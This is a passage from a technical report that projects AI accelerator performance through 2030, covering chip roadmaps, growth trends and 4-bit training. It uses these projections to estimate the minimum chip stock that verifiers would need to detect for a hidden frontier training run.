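| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | Late 2025 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | Shipped |
| Nvidia Rubin | Autumn 2026 | 2 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | Shipped |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, original plan | 2027 | 4 | 8 (inferred) | 35 | 70 (inferred) | Announced |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, reported change | 2027 | 2 | 4 (inferred) | 17.5 (inferred) | 35 (inferred) | Inferred |
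| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Announced |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 8 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | Shipped |
| AMD MI455X | July 2026 | 8 (inferred) | 10 (inferred) | 20 | 40 | Announced (launched) |
| AMD MI500 | 2027 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Announced |
| Google TPU (Ironwood) | November 2025 | 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | None | Shipped |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Shipped |

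The Blackwell rows are for the liquid-cooled versions in 72-package racks. The B200 in ordinary eight-chip servers is about 10% slower. The FP8 figure for the original Rubin Ultra comes from the 5 exaFLOP/s Nvidia announced for a 144-package rack. The FP4 figure is based on the advertised 100 petaFLOP/s and the assumption that the ratio of sparse to dense throughput is the same as in Rubin.

AMD's MI455X is listed as 14% faster than Rubin in both FP8 and FP4, so a verifier who wants the fastest chip on the market has to consider AMD as well as Nvidia. But when AMD launched the MI355X, it quoted about 10 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 20 in FP4, twice the dense speeds, and the MI455X figures should be checked for the same doubling. The BF16 entry assumes that the MI455X, like AMD's earlier chips, runs half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit. Nvidia abandoned that ratio with Rubin, and AMD may have too.

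AMD builds its packages from more and smaller dies, so die counts are comparable only within one maker's range.

Google's Ironwood roughly matches Blackwell in 8-bit throughput. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects its successor, an eighth-generation TPU, to use the same advanced manufacturing process as Amazon's Trainium3. Trainium3 is much slower per package, and it takes seven to match one Rubin. A hidden stock of Trainium chips would therefore need correspondingly more chips, though not necessarily more total computing capacity.

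### When a new generation doesn't speed up training

Blackwell Ultra shows that a new generation does not always raise P. Nvidia advertised it as 1.5 times as fast as Blackwell, which is accurate for dense FP4 (up from 10 to 15 petaFLOP/s), but the BF16 and FP8 speeds did not change. The formula therefore gives a developer who trains in BF16 or FP8 the same number of packages for either chip. Memory also grew by about half, to 288 gigabytes, which could help a little because the developer can split the model across fewer chips, and they spend less time exchanging data. That gain would show up in utilization rather than in P.

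Nvidia designed the upgrade mainly for inference. Serving a model to many users takes a lot of memory, and operators can often convert a finished model to 4-bit numbers with little loss. Amazon made a similar choice with Trainium3, which is nearly twice as fast as Trainium2 in 8-bit but no faster in 16-bit.

Rubin's throughput is 1.6 times Blackwell Ultra's in BF16, 3.5 times in FP8 and 2.3 times in dense FP4. Somebody repeating a run that originally used BF16 would have to switch to FP8 to get most of the benefit, which would probably mean reworking some of the training code.

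How far a gain can continue also depends on its source. A Blackwell package is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, but it contains two dies instead of one, so each die is only 1.26 times as fast. Rubin keeps two dies, and each is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell die. Rubin's BF16 speed rose far less, so most of the gain came from devoting more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. A chip maker can't repeat that indefinitely without moving training to number formats with even fewer bits.

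Nvidia projects that training a model of 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month would take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs. This is close to the case that worries a verifier, since the model is about as big as the reference run would produce and the deadline is a month. The fourfold saving exceeds both the 3.5-fold rise in FP8 speed and the 3.5-fold rise in dense FP4 speed over the original Blackwell. Nvidia must therefore be assuming either that Rubin GPUs stay busier, perhaps because the links between them are twice as fast, or that the two generations train in different formats.

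*Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) explicitly hypothesizes a lower figure than Nvidia's projection, with most existing workloads running 1.5 to 2 times as fast on Rubin as on Blackwell Ultra if nobody adapts them. This is a reasonable guess for a workload that stays in BF16 or depends mostly on moving data, and the gap between the two estimates is too large to ignore.

### AMD's factor of 1,000

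In January 2026, AMD said its MI500 series, planned for 2027, was on track for up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the MI300X, released in 2023. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra platforms facing design spec issues* places the launch in the second half of 2027. If AMD's performance claim referred to single packages, it would invalidate every estimate of the minimum chip stock.

AMD's thousandfold claim for the MI500 compares a rack with an MI300X platform, which has eight chips, and uses projected theoretical peaks, according to AMD's footnote. AMD did not give the number of packages in the rack or the number formats. The claim can't refer to single packages. An MI300X has a dense peak of 1.31 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit and 2.61 in 8-bit, so a thousandfold increase would mean 1,300 to 2,600 petaFLOP/s per package. That is 33 to 65 times the FP4 speed of the MI455X, and AMD would have to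 achieve it about a year after that chip.

The missing details make a large difference. Eight MI300X chips do 20.9 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit, so the new rack would have to reach about 20,900. Suppose AMD measured the new rack in FP4:

- With 256 packages in the rack, each would do 82 petaFLOP/s, about twice the speed of an MI455X.
- With 72 packages, each would do 290 petaFLOP/s, about seven times the speed of an MI455X.

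A doubling in one generation is believable, but a sevenfold gain is much less so. In the version with 256 packages, the factor of 1,000 consists of 32 times as many chips, a doubling from the switch to 4-bit numbers, and a speed-up of about 16 times per chip at equal precision. The MI455X already achieves almost half of that 16-fold speed-up. If AMD used the 16-bit speed as its baseline, all the required speeds fall by half, and an MI500 would barely need to be faster than an MI455X.

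None of these is a specification. The MI500's row in the table has to stay empty until AMD publishes a dense FP8 speed per package, which is needed to set P.

### How well the roadmaps have held

Nvidia's dates for its main chips have been fairly reliable. It first put Rubin on a public roadmap in June 2024, and the chip shipped in the second half of 2026, as planned. Blackwell slipped by a few months. In August 2024 Nvidia said it had changed one of the masks used to print the chip because too many chips were coming out defective, and volume production began only around the end of that year. A delay of that length hardly matters for an estimate four years ahead.

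Rubin's speed also stayed close to the plan. The rack figures from March 2025 imply 16.7 petaFLOP/s per package in FP8, and the product page now lists 17.5. Memory bandwidth changed much more, from 13 terabytes a second in the 2025 plan to 22 at the January 2026 launch and 19.2 on the current page. The drop is consistent with Wccftech's report that Nvidia had trouble getting its suppliers' faster memory to work with the chip. Slower memory doesn't change P, but it can leave the chip idle while data loads.

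Chip makers can also drop a chip from their roadmaps. In September 2025 Nvidia unveiled the Rubin CPX, a cheaper companion chip for processing very long inputs. By March 2026 it had disappeared from the roadmap. Lockwood concludes that Nvidia had abandoned it within three months of announcing it, though The Next Platform says it may be too early to write it off. The CPX was an inference product, so dropping it doesn't affect a training estimate, but it shows how early Nvidia now announces products.

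The doubt about Rubin Ultra matters most for the table. In March 2026, Nvidia was still planning four compute dies per package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). At the end of June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had switched to two dies because of "manufacturing execution concerns". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) estimates that the two-die version would be about half as powerful, but stresses that the information is unofficial.

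The engineering reasons are convincing, however. Each die is already close to the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*, reports that four dies and their memory would need a package 7.5 to 8 times that size, with poor yields and high costs. Cooling would also be hard. Nvidia has not confirmed the change, but two separate outlets report it and give compatible reasons, so the two-die version is the better assumption.

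If the reports are right, Rubin Ultra will have roughly the same P as Rubin, unless Nvidia raises the clock speed or improves the dies. A violator would then need twice as many packages in 2027 and after as with the four-die version. A cautious inspector could keep the four-die figure, since a higher P gives a smaller minimum stock. The change would matter little to inspectors who count dies or follow wafers through the factory, because the amount of silicon would be about the same either way.

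Kyber, the rack designed for Rubin Ultra, has similar problems. It was due in 2027 and would connect 144 packages, twice as many as the current Oberon rack. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported a delay of more than a year, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) traces the problem to the circuit board that carries every link between the GPUs. The board has 78 layers, covers nearly a square metre, and avoids the need for more than 20,000 cables. Nvidia planned to join two Oberon racks back to back as a stopgap but reportedly dropped the idea after its largest customers objected. The group of eight optically linked racks will probably be late too.

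Nvidia's public replies have been brief. It told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but did not answer follow-up questions, so it might have meant either the original roadmap or a revised one. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, reports that Nvidia denied the delay and that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on the chips themselves. A week later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of the current Rubin systems but did not address the delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In Nvidia's November results, interim chief executive Colette Kress said "our roadmap is on track", again without details.

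The rack design affects the minimum stock less than the die count does. A delay to the Kyber rack doesn't change the speed of each package, and Nvidia can sell Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks. But the delay does limit how many GPUs can exchange data at the highest speed, which may lower utilization for very large models.

Nvidia has not published a speed for Feynman, which is due in 2028. It has said only that it will stack the dies and use custom memory. The Next Platform guesses that each package will have at least eight compute dies, because it expects the next generation of lithography machines to halve the largest printable die. Eight half-size dies would cover the same area as the four full-size ones that Nvidia reportedly just abandoned, so the guess looks optimistic unless stacking saves a lot of space. Lockwood noticed that Huang talked less about Feynman in 2026 than in 2025, and took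 this as a sign that the design could still change.

Overall, Nvidia's plans have been most dependable on the speed of each die and least dependable on the number of dies per package and packages per rack. An estimate that relies on announced chips should therefore vary the die count first.

### Launch, volume shipment and a useful stock

A chip's launch date is a poor guide to when anyone will have enough chips for a frontier run. Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026 and in March described the chips as "now in full production", according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier*. In July, however, Nvidia was still saying that the platform "is ramping into full production", and deliveries to the first eight cloud companies were due to begin in the autumn, according to TNW's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*. Nvidia thus announced full production at least half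 a year before general deliveries.

Sales figures are better evidence. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. If Nvidia earned between $50,000 and $100,000 per package, including its share of the processors, switches and other rack parts, it sold 200,000 to 400,000 packages. The price is an assumption, but even at $100,000 per package, Nvidia was clearly shipping in volume.

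It is also far more than one run requires. With 50% utilization and a 30-day deadline, the central reference run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 57,000 Rubins at 17.5 petaFLOP/s each, compared with 507,000 H100s. Some single projects are already within about a factor of two of that number. Nvidia and the Japanese company Noetra plan a national AI facility with 27,500 Rubins, which could finish the reference run in about two months if it did nothing else.

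Buyers then need time to make the chips work together. Microsoft had its first Blackwell rack running in October 2024, but by Lockwood's account, OpenAI's first model trained even partly on such racks, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025. The first trained entirely on them, GPT-5.3-Codex, followed in February 2026. These models came out 14 to 16 months after the first working rack and nearly two years after Blackwell was announced in March 2024. Some of that time went into building large clusters and some into the training itself, so technical problems alone caused a shorter delay. Someone who acquired the same racks later would also benefit from earlier users' fixes.

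This delay gives a rough cutoff for which chips on the roadmap could be used in a 2030 frontier run. A chip that first ships in the second half of 2028, as Feynman should, could fill large clusters during 2029 and be ready in time. One that first ships in late 2030 would be too scarce and too new for a run that year.

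## Projecting the top chip of 2030

Nvidia has announced speeds for its chips up to 2027. For Feynman, due in 2028, it has given only a date and a few design features. Estimating P for 2030 therefore means extending the series, and the result depends heavily on the growth rate. Studies of real chips have found rates of 36% and 60% a year. Over four years, a chip's speed rises 3.4-fold at the lower rate and 6.6-fold at the higher one, which makes the minimum stock roughly half what it would be at the lower rate.

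### Three measures of past growth

The lower rate is the long-run trend for 16-bit peak speed, which Epoch AI puts at 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI's dataset covers more than 180 accelerators, with speeds mostly from the makers' data sheets. It includes a chip if somebody trained a notable model on it, if a large cloud company rents it out for machine learning, or if its maker clearly designed it for machine learning. The dataset therefore contains gaming cards such as the GeForce RTX 4090 as well as the H100, so the trend describes the typical chip more than the fastest one.

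It also mostly leaves out tensor cores, the circuits that Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply tables of numbers. Epoch treats them as an additional improvement. The H100 enters the 16-bit series at about 130 trillion FLOP/s, its speed without tensor cores, although training uses the full 989 trillion. (The series isn't entirely consistent, since the B200 enters at its tensor-core speed.)

The higher rate comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers only the machines that matter most for large training runs. It fitted a trend to the 16-bit speeds of 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating, between January 2019 and February 2025. These systems became 2.5 times as fast each year. About half of that growth came from using more chips and half from faster chips, which improved 1.6-fold a year (90% interval 1.5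 to 1.7). The chips improved faster than the general trend, which the paper attributes to owners of leading supercomputers mostly buying leading chips.

That is probably the main reason, but the rate also depends on when owners replaced their hardware. Three Nvidia chips dominate the data. The V100 supplied over 90% of installed performance from 2019 to 2021, the A100 had overtaken it by 2023, and the H100 passed half of the total by July 2024. Measured by release dates, the rate is closer to 1.5-fold a year, because the H100 came out just over five years after the V100 and is eight times as fast.

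A third figure comes from comparing two Nvidia chips. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, from 2025, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, from 2016, or growth of 1.76-fold a year. The measure is unusual because it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. The GB300 does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second and the P100 about 19 trillion 16-bit ones, which gives a ratio of just under 200 after adjusting for bits. In 16-bit operations alone, the gain is about 130-fold.

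Much of that gain came in a single step. With tensor cores, the V100 was six times as fast as the P100, which was only 14 months older. From the V100 onwards, growth was much slower:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak, accelerators of all kinds | 2016–2025 | 1.36× | 3.4× |
| 16-bit peak per chip, leading supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 6.6× |
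| Bit-adjusted peak, P100 to GB300 | 2016–2025 | 1.76× | 9.5× |
| 16-bit peak with tensor cores, V100 to GB300 | 2017–2025 | 1.45× | 4.4× |

The bottom row is the best guide to how quickly Nvidia's fastest chip improves at a fixed precision, because it compares only top chips and starts after the jump in performance from tensor cores.

### Why performance per dollar answers a different question

Epoch also estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Although this rate falls between the 36% and 60% rates, it isn't a suitable compromise between them, because the formula for the minimum stock doesn't include prices. If chips got cheaper but no faster, a violator would need just as many of them.

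Performance per dollar can change much more or much less than performance per chip. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, although its 16-bit peak of 920 trillion FLOP/s is slightly lower. This is partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while H100 prices include Nvidia's profit. Someone who replaced H100s with TPUs would spend far less but need a few more chips. The GB300 has 200 times the performance of the P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so its performance per dollar is only 37 times as high.

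The 49% rate is also based on an average over all chips sold in a quarter, so it changes when buyers switch chips. Computing power per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell took over sales. The rate is useful instead for estimating what a hidden stock would cost. If it held for four years, the same budget would buy about five times as much computing power.

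### Testing the trends on Rubin

The H100 came out in the autumn of 2022 and Rubin shipped four years later, so the two chips allow a simple test over the same span as a forecast from 2026 to 2030. Starting from the H100's speeds, the two growth rates would have predicted the following (dense petaFLOP/s per package):

| | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Predicted for 2026 at 36% a year | 3.4 | 6.8 |
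| Predicted for 2026 at 60% a year | 6.5 | 13 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 4.0 | 17.5 |

Rubin's 16-bit speed is 18% higher than the 36% trend predicts, an error that hardly matters when C is uncertain by a factor of two. The 60% trend's 16-bit prediction is much too high. Both trends underpredict Rubin's 8-bit speed, the 36% trend by a factor of 2.6. Rubin's 8-bit speed is almost nine times the H100's, equivalent to growth of 72% a year.

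The 16-bit projection did well partly because it started from the H100, which was already well above the trend. Growth of 36% a year predicts only 2.2 petaFLOP/s for Rubin when starting from the A100 of 2020, and 2.1 when starting from the V100, about half the real speed. Actual growth from each of these three chips to Rubin was 42% to 49% a year. Applying 36% to the top chip will therefore probably give a somewhat low forecast, even if the number format never changes.

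### Where the gains came from

The 8-bit error makes more sense once the gain is split into its parts:

| Source of 8-bit gain | H100 to Blackwell | Blackwell to Rubin | H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dies per package | 2.0× | 1.0× | 2.0× |
| Faster 16-bit arithmetic per die | 1.26× | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| Extra speed in 8-bit | 1.0× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| Total | 2.5× | 3.5× | 8.8× |

Improvement of each die at constant precision, which is the part that resembles an ordinary trend, only doubled its speed in four years.

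In *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis report, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain how Nvidia achieved the 3.5-fold gain over Blackwell. Nvidia increased the number of cores per package from 160 to 224, a factor of 1.4, and raised the clock speed from 1.90 to 2.38 gigahertz, a factor of 1.25. It also made the tensor cores twice as wide, so each does twice as many operations per clock cycle, but only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Multiplying the three factors gives 3.5. Chu and colleagues interpret the focus on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers as a bet that most training and inference will abandon 16-bit formats.

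Better manufacturing made this possible. Nvidia moved to a 3-nanometre process for Rubin, which has 336 billion transistors, 60% more than Blackwell, on the same number of full-size compute dies. Nvidia also moved the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate small dies. This presumably freed space for arithmetic, but Nvidia can't free the same space again in the next generation.

Rubin also draws more power, up to 2,300 watts per package, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell. At its top setting, it uses 64% more power than the 1,400-watt Blackwell for 60% more 16-bit speed, so it does no more 16-bit arithmetic per watt. Nvidia also offers a more efficient 1,800-watt setting. According to Chu and colleagues, the highest setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less.

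More dies, more cores and a faster clock all need electricity, so power is better treated as a limit on those factors than as a separate source of speed to multiply with them.

### Which gains can continue to 2030

The switch to fewer bits offers the least further gain, at least in FP8, because a second doubling would take space from other circuits. Training in FP4 is the obvious next step and would immediately double P on existing chips. The 2030 cases below assume FP8, so a verifier who expects FP4 training to work should double their values of P.

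Adding dies side by side is also getting harder. Wccftech cites the high cost of a package with four full-size dies and the risk that heat and mechanical stress will warp it. As early as April 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited foundry plans still based on two dies for Rubin Ultra.

The reported alternative is to mount two ordinary packages on one board. Wccftech relays a claim that this would not reduce computing performance, since the product would still contain four dies. It would complicate verification, because the same silicon would count as one accelerator if inspectors counted boards and as two if they counted packages.

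Stacking dies vertically would keep the package smaller, and Nvidia plans to do this with Feynman. 凤凰网's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026), which relays a report by the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes, describes how TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, can divide a large chip into smaller pieces and stack them. Signals then travel a shorter distance, which raises bandwidth and saves power.

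TSMC seems to be preparing for heavy demand for chip stacking. It had planned capacity to process about 20,000 wafers a month for stacking by the end of 2026 and now plans 50,000 by the end of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026). The article attributes the increase to demand from Nvidia, AMD and others, and to an earlier production date for Feynman. This is an anonymous supply-chain report, but the expansion is large enough to suggest that stacking will be an ordinary technique by 2030.

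Stacking may still add less arithmetic capacity than the word suggests. The Next Platform notes that the easier option is to stack cache, the small fast memory that holds data close to the cores, and use the freed area for more cores. Stacking one compute die on another would add much more speed but also much more heat, and the lower die's heat would have to escape through the upper one. Rubin already needs a reinforced package and a layer of liquid metal to carry its heat to the cooling plate.

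Better silicon is the most dependable source of further gains. The same Chinese reports expect Feynman to use TSMC's A16 process, an upgraded version of its 2-nanometre technology, which would allow more transistors per die and less energy per operation. The size of the energy saving is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt in leading supercomputers rose 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because chips became more efficient. But the data-center power figures of 1.45 kilowatts per H100 and 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin imply that 16-bit performance per watt grew only about 1.24-fold a year from the H100 to Rubin.

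Memory is more likely to limit how much of P a training run can use than to limit P itself. At launch, Nvidia announced 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for Rubin, or about 1.26 terabytes a second for each petaFLOP/s of FP8. A package with 60 petaFLOP/s would need about 75 terabytes a second to keep that ratio, about 2.4 times what Nvidia announced for the original Rubin Ultra. Feynman's custom memory may provide that much, but suppliers have already struggled with Rubin's memory, and a chip will have lower utilization if its memory is too slow for its compute.

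### Three cases for a 2030 package

These limits lead to three values of P in dense FP8:

| Case | Basis | PetaFLOP/s | H100e | Power per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Speed of the announced four-die Rubin Ultra | 35 | 18 | 1.4–2.0 kW |
| Central | Four Feynman dies, or 36% a year after Rubin | 56–60 | 28–30 | 2.3–3.4 kW |
| High | 60% a year after Rubin | 115 | 58 | 4.7–6.4 kW |

The power column is a check on whether each case is physically reasonable. It starts from Rubin's 2,300 watts and assumes that performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.24 to 1.34 a year until 2030.

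The low case of 35 petaFLOP/s originally assumed that progress would stop at the four-die Rubin Ultra. If Nvidia has cancelled that design and progress stops at Rubin, the top Nvidia package in 2030 will still be at about 17.5 petaFLOP/s, so 35 is no longer a floor. It remains a sensible low value because reaching it requires only a doubling over Rubin in four years, or 19% a year, which would be slow by historical standards.

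Two separate calculations support the central case. The first starts from a Rubin die, which does 8.75 petaFLOP/s. If a Feynman die drew 30% more power and did about 23% more work per watt, it would reach 14 petaFLOP/s, and four of them would reach 56. The second applies the 36% annual trend to Rubin's 17.5 petaFLOP/s, which gives 60 after four years.

The agreement between them offers only limited reassurance because it depends on Feynman having four compute dies. Nvidia hasn't said how many it will have, and with two, the package would reach only 28. Four dies would draw nearly 6 kilowatts, far more than the table shows for this case, because a 23% gain in performance per watt over two years is lower than either historical rate implies. A real package at this speed would probably need better efficiency or much stronger cooling.

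The trend calculation has two errors that nearly cancel. It uses a growth rate of 36% a year, but Nvidia's top chips have improved faster. It also runs for four years, to a chip released in late 2030, but a chip that buyers could have in bulk that year would have to ship by about autumn 2029. Growth of 45% a year for three years gives 53 petaFLOP/s, close to the central value. Over the same three years, 36% growth would give 44 petaFLOP/s and 60% would give 72.

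In the high case, a package would need four dies that are each 3.3 times as fast as Rubin's, or about eight full-size dies at the speed guessed for Feynman. Making dies that fast would take a very large improvement in two or three years, and fitting eight in a package would probably require stacking compute dies and cooling the stack. Either seems unlikely by 2030, though accelerator performance has jumped several times in ways that no trend would have predicted. Repeating the last four years of FP8 growth would give 155 petaFLOP/s, which is more than the high case, but part of that growth came from doubling the number of dies and moving from 16-bit to 8-bit.

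The upper cases would be slightly higher if AMD's MI455X really does 20 petaFLOP/s in dense FP8. The same growth rates starting from that chip give 68 and 131 petaFLOP/s instead of 60 and 115. The central case is the best single estimate, but half as many high-case chips would be enough to repeat the training run, and a search designed around the central case would miss them.

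## From advertised speed to delivered training speed

The training speed a chip delivers depends on the run's number format and the chip's utilization, and either could change by 2030. A developer who managed to train in 4-bit instead of 8-bit would need fewer chips. If faster chips spent more time waiting for data, utilization would fall and the developer would need more of them.

### How training with few bits works

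FP4, the 4-bit format on current chips, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The numbers in a training run vary in size by many orders of magnitude, so the software has to rescale them before converting them to FP4.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, describes how to do this with NVFP4, the company's version of the format. The software splits each table of numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scaling factor. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.030. Dividing it by a factor of 0.005 gives 6, the largest value FP4 can hold. A neighbouring 0.012 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and becomes 0.010 when the chip multiplies by the factor. That is a 17% error, but using a single factor for the whole table would be much worse. If the table contained a 3.0 anywhere, the factor would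 have to be 0.5, and both 0.030 and 0.012 would round to zero. Each factor takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit per number.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. If the software always rounds 2.4 down to 2, the errors are all in the same direction and add up over the run's many parameter updates (about 1.7 million for Nvidia's main test model). Nvidia therefore uses random rounding for the numbers that determine those updates. It rounds 2.4 up to 3 40% of the time and down to 2 60% of the time, so the average is still 2.4.

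Nvidia's software also mixes neighbouring numbers before some multiplications, so that one very large value doesn't dominate its block, and it scales the parameters in blocks of 16 by 16. Training reads the parameter table along its rows to make a prediction and along its columns to work out the adjustments, and square blocks give the same rounded values in both directions.

The calculations most sensitive to rounding stay in higher precision. The chip multiplies 4-bit numbers but adds the products in a more precise format, and the software keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters so that small adjustments aren't rounded away. Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, stays at 16 bits or more, as do about 16% of the linear layers, the large parameter tables where most of the arithmetic takes place. When Nvidia tried 4-bit arithmetic in all the linear layers,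 training diverged, meaning the model's errors started to grow instead of shrinking.

FP8 training uses the same techniques, but an 8-bit format has up to 256 values, so blocks can be larger (128 numbers in a typical recipe) and fewer layers need to stay in higher precision.

### How well it works

Researchers judge a number format by training the same model in that format and in a more precise one, then comparing the losses. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

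In 2024, DeepSeek largely settled whether training in 8-bit precision makes a model worse. Before pretraining V3, it trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, in both FP8 and BF16. According to its technical report, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. This difference is small enough to ignore when estimating the minimum chip stock.

The evidence for 4-bit training is newer and comes mostly from Nvidia, which sells the chips that benefit:

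| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia 12B, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | About 1.5% | FP8 |
| Nemotron-H 8B, 2026 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 5 × 10²² | Under 1.2% | BF16 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano test, 2026 | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 2 × 10²² | Under 0.81% | BF16 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | Under 0.4% | Short BF16 branches |

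Despite the gap, the 12-billion-parameter model was almost as capable as its FP8 counterpart. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the FP8 model scored 62.62%. It did worse at programming, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, but Nvidia suspects that difference is noise.

Nemotron 3 Ultra is the most relevant case because of its size. Nvidia calls it the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training it knows of (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). The run was nine times as large as the 12B model's run nine months earlier, but the reference run is about 200 times larger than Ultra's. Nvidia had no complete BF16 version to compare it with. Instead, at three points in the run, it switched a copy of the model to BF16, trained it for another 74 billion tokens, and measured how much it improved. Each branch lasted only 0.4% as long as the whole run, so it may not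 have recovered everything lost to 4-bit training.

The run also diverged twice. The first divergence came after about 8 trillion tokens, because Nvidia had tried to save time by summing some adjustments in 16 bits instead of 32. Engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and restored the 32-bit sums. The second, at around 16 trillion tokens, was never explained. Switching everything to BF16 didn't fix it, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause, but Nvidia ended the run early, at 20 trillion tokens.

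Small experiments are a poor guide to these problems. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several recipes and found that weaker ones often looked better early on. The ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. Their 8B model, with every layer in 4-bit, trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) reports progress in moving every block of a model, including part of attention, to 4-bit, but its tests used 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, far too few tokens to reveal a failure like that.

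A loss gap can also be expressed as the extra training needed to close it. In Nvidia's comparison on an 8B model, the loss gap was about 1.5% with NVFP4 and 2.5% with MXFP4, an open 4-bit standard with larger blocks and coarser scaling factors. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.4% would take about 13% more training. A frontier model would probably need more than that, because its loss falls more slowly with each extra token. Developers can avoid some of this extra training by finishing the run in higher precision.

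Training in 4-bit precision works at 2023 frontier scale, but nobody has publicly shown that it works at 2026 frontier scale. At least one developer will very likely have managed it by 2030.

### The speed-up from 4-bit arithmetic

Rubin's dense peak is twice as high in FP4 as in FP8, but a whole run would gain less than that because part of the arithmetic stays in a slower format. Let f be the share of the arithmetic that moves to 4-bit, s the chip's speed in 4-bit relative to 8-bit, and r the time that each remaining operation takes relative to 8-bit. Compared with a run entirely in 8-bit, the arithmetic becomes faster by a factor of:

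**1 / (f/s + (1 − f) × r)**

If f is 84%, as in Nvidia's 12B model (leaving attention aside), the result depends heavily on what happens to the other 16%:

| Chip | 4-bit speed relative to 8-bit | Speed-up with the rest in FP8 | Speed-up with the rest in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2× | 1.72× | 1.35× |
| GB300 | 3× | 2.27× | 1.67× |
| Rubin | 2× | 1.72× | 0.89× |

On Rubin, a 4-bit run that kept 16% of its arithmetic in BF16 would be slower than a run entirely in FP8, because Rubin's BF16 speed is so low. Real FP8 runs also keep a few layers in BF16, so the two would be about equally fast. Anyone training in 4-bit on Rubin would therefore want the sensitive layers in FP8. Nvidia's report says this should work, but Nvidia didn't test it at scale in its 12B, 8B and Ultra experiments.

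At 40% utilization in FP8, arithmetic at the chip's peak speed would fill only 40% of the run. If the other 60% didn't shrink, a 1.72-fold speed-up of the arithmetic would make the whole run only 1.2 times as fast. Some of that 60% does shrink, because 4-bit numbers take half as long to move as 8-bit ones, so the overall speed-up for a chip like Rubin should fall between 1.2 and 1.7.

NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* gives a higher figure, with pretraining of Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B model about 1.9 times as fast in NVFP4 as in FP8. The two runs may have used different hardware. If both used the GB300, where the theoretical limit on the speedup is 2.27 times, the figure is quite plausible.

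### Utilization in real runs

The best recent measurement of utilization comes from Nvidia, which reports 1,648 trillion useful operations a second per GB300 when training DeepSeek-V3 with its June 2026 software. That is 66% of the chip's BF16 peak, 33% of its FP8 peak and 11% of its dense FP4 peak. The software described alongside the measurement runs even attention in 8-bit, so the FP8 figure of 33% is the most appropriate.

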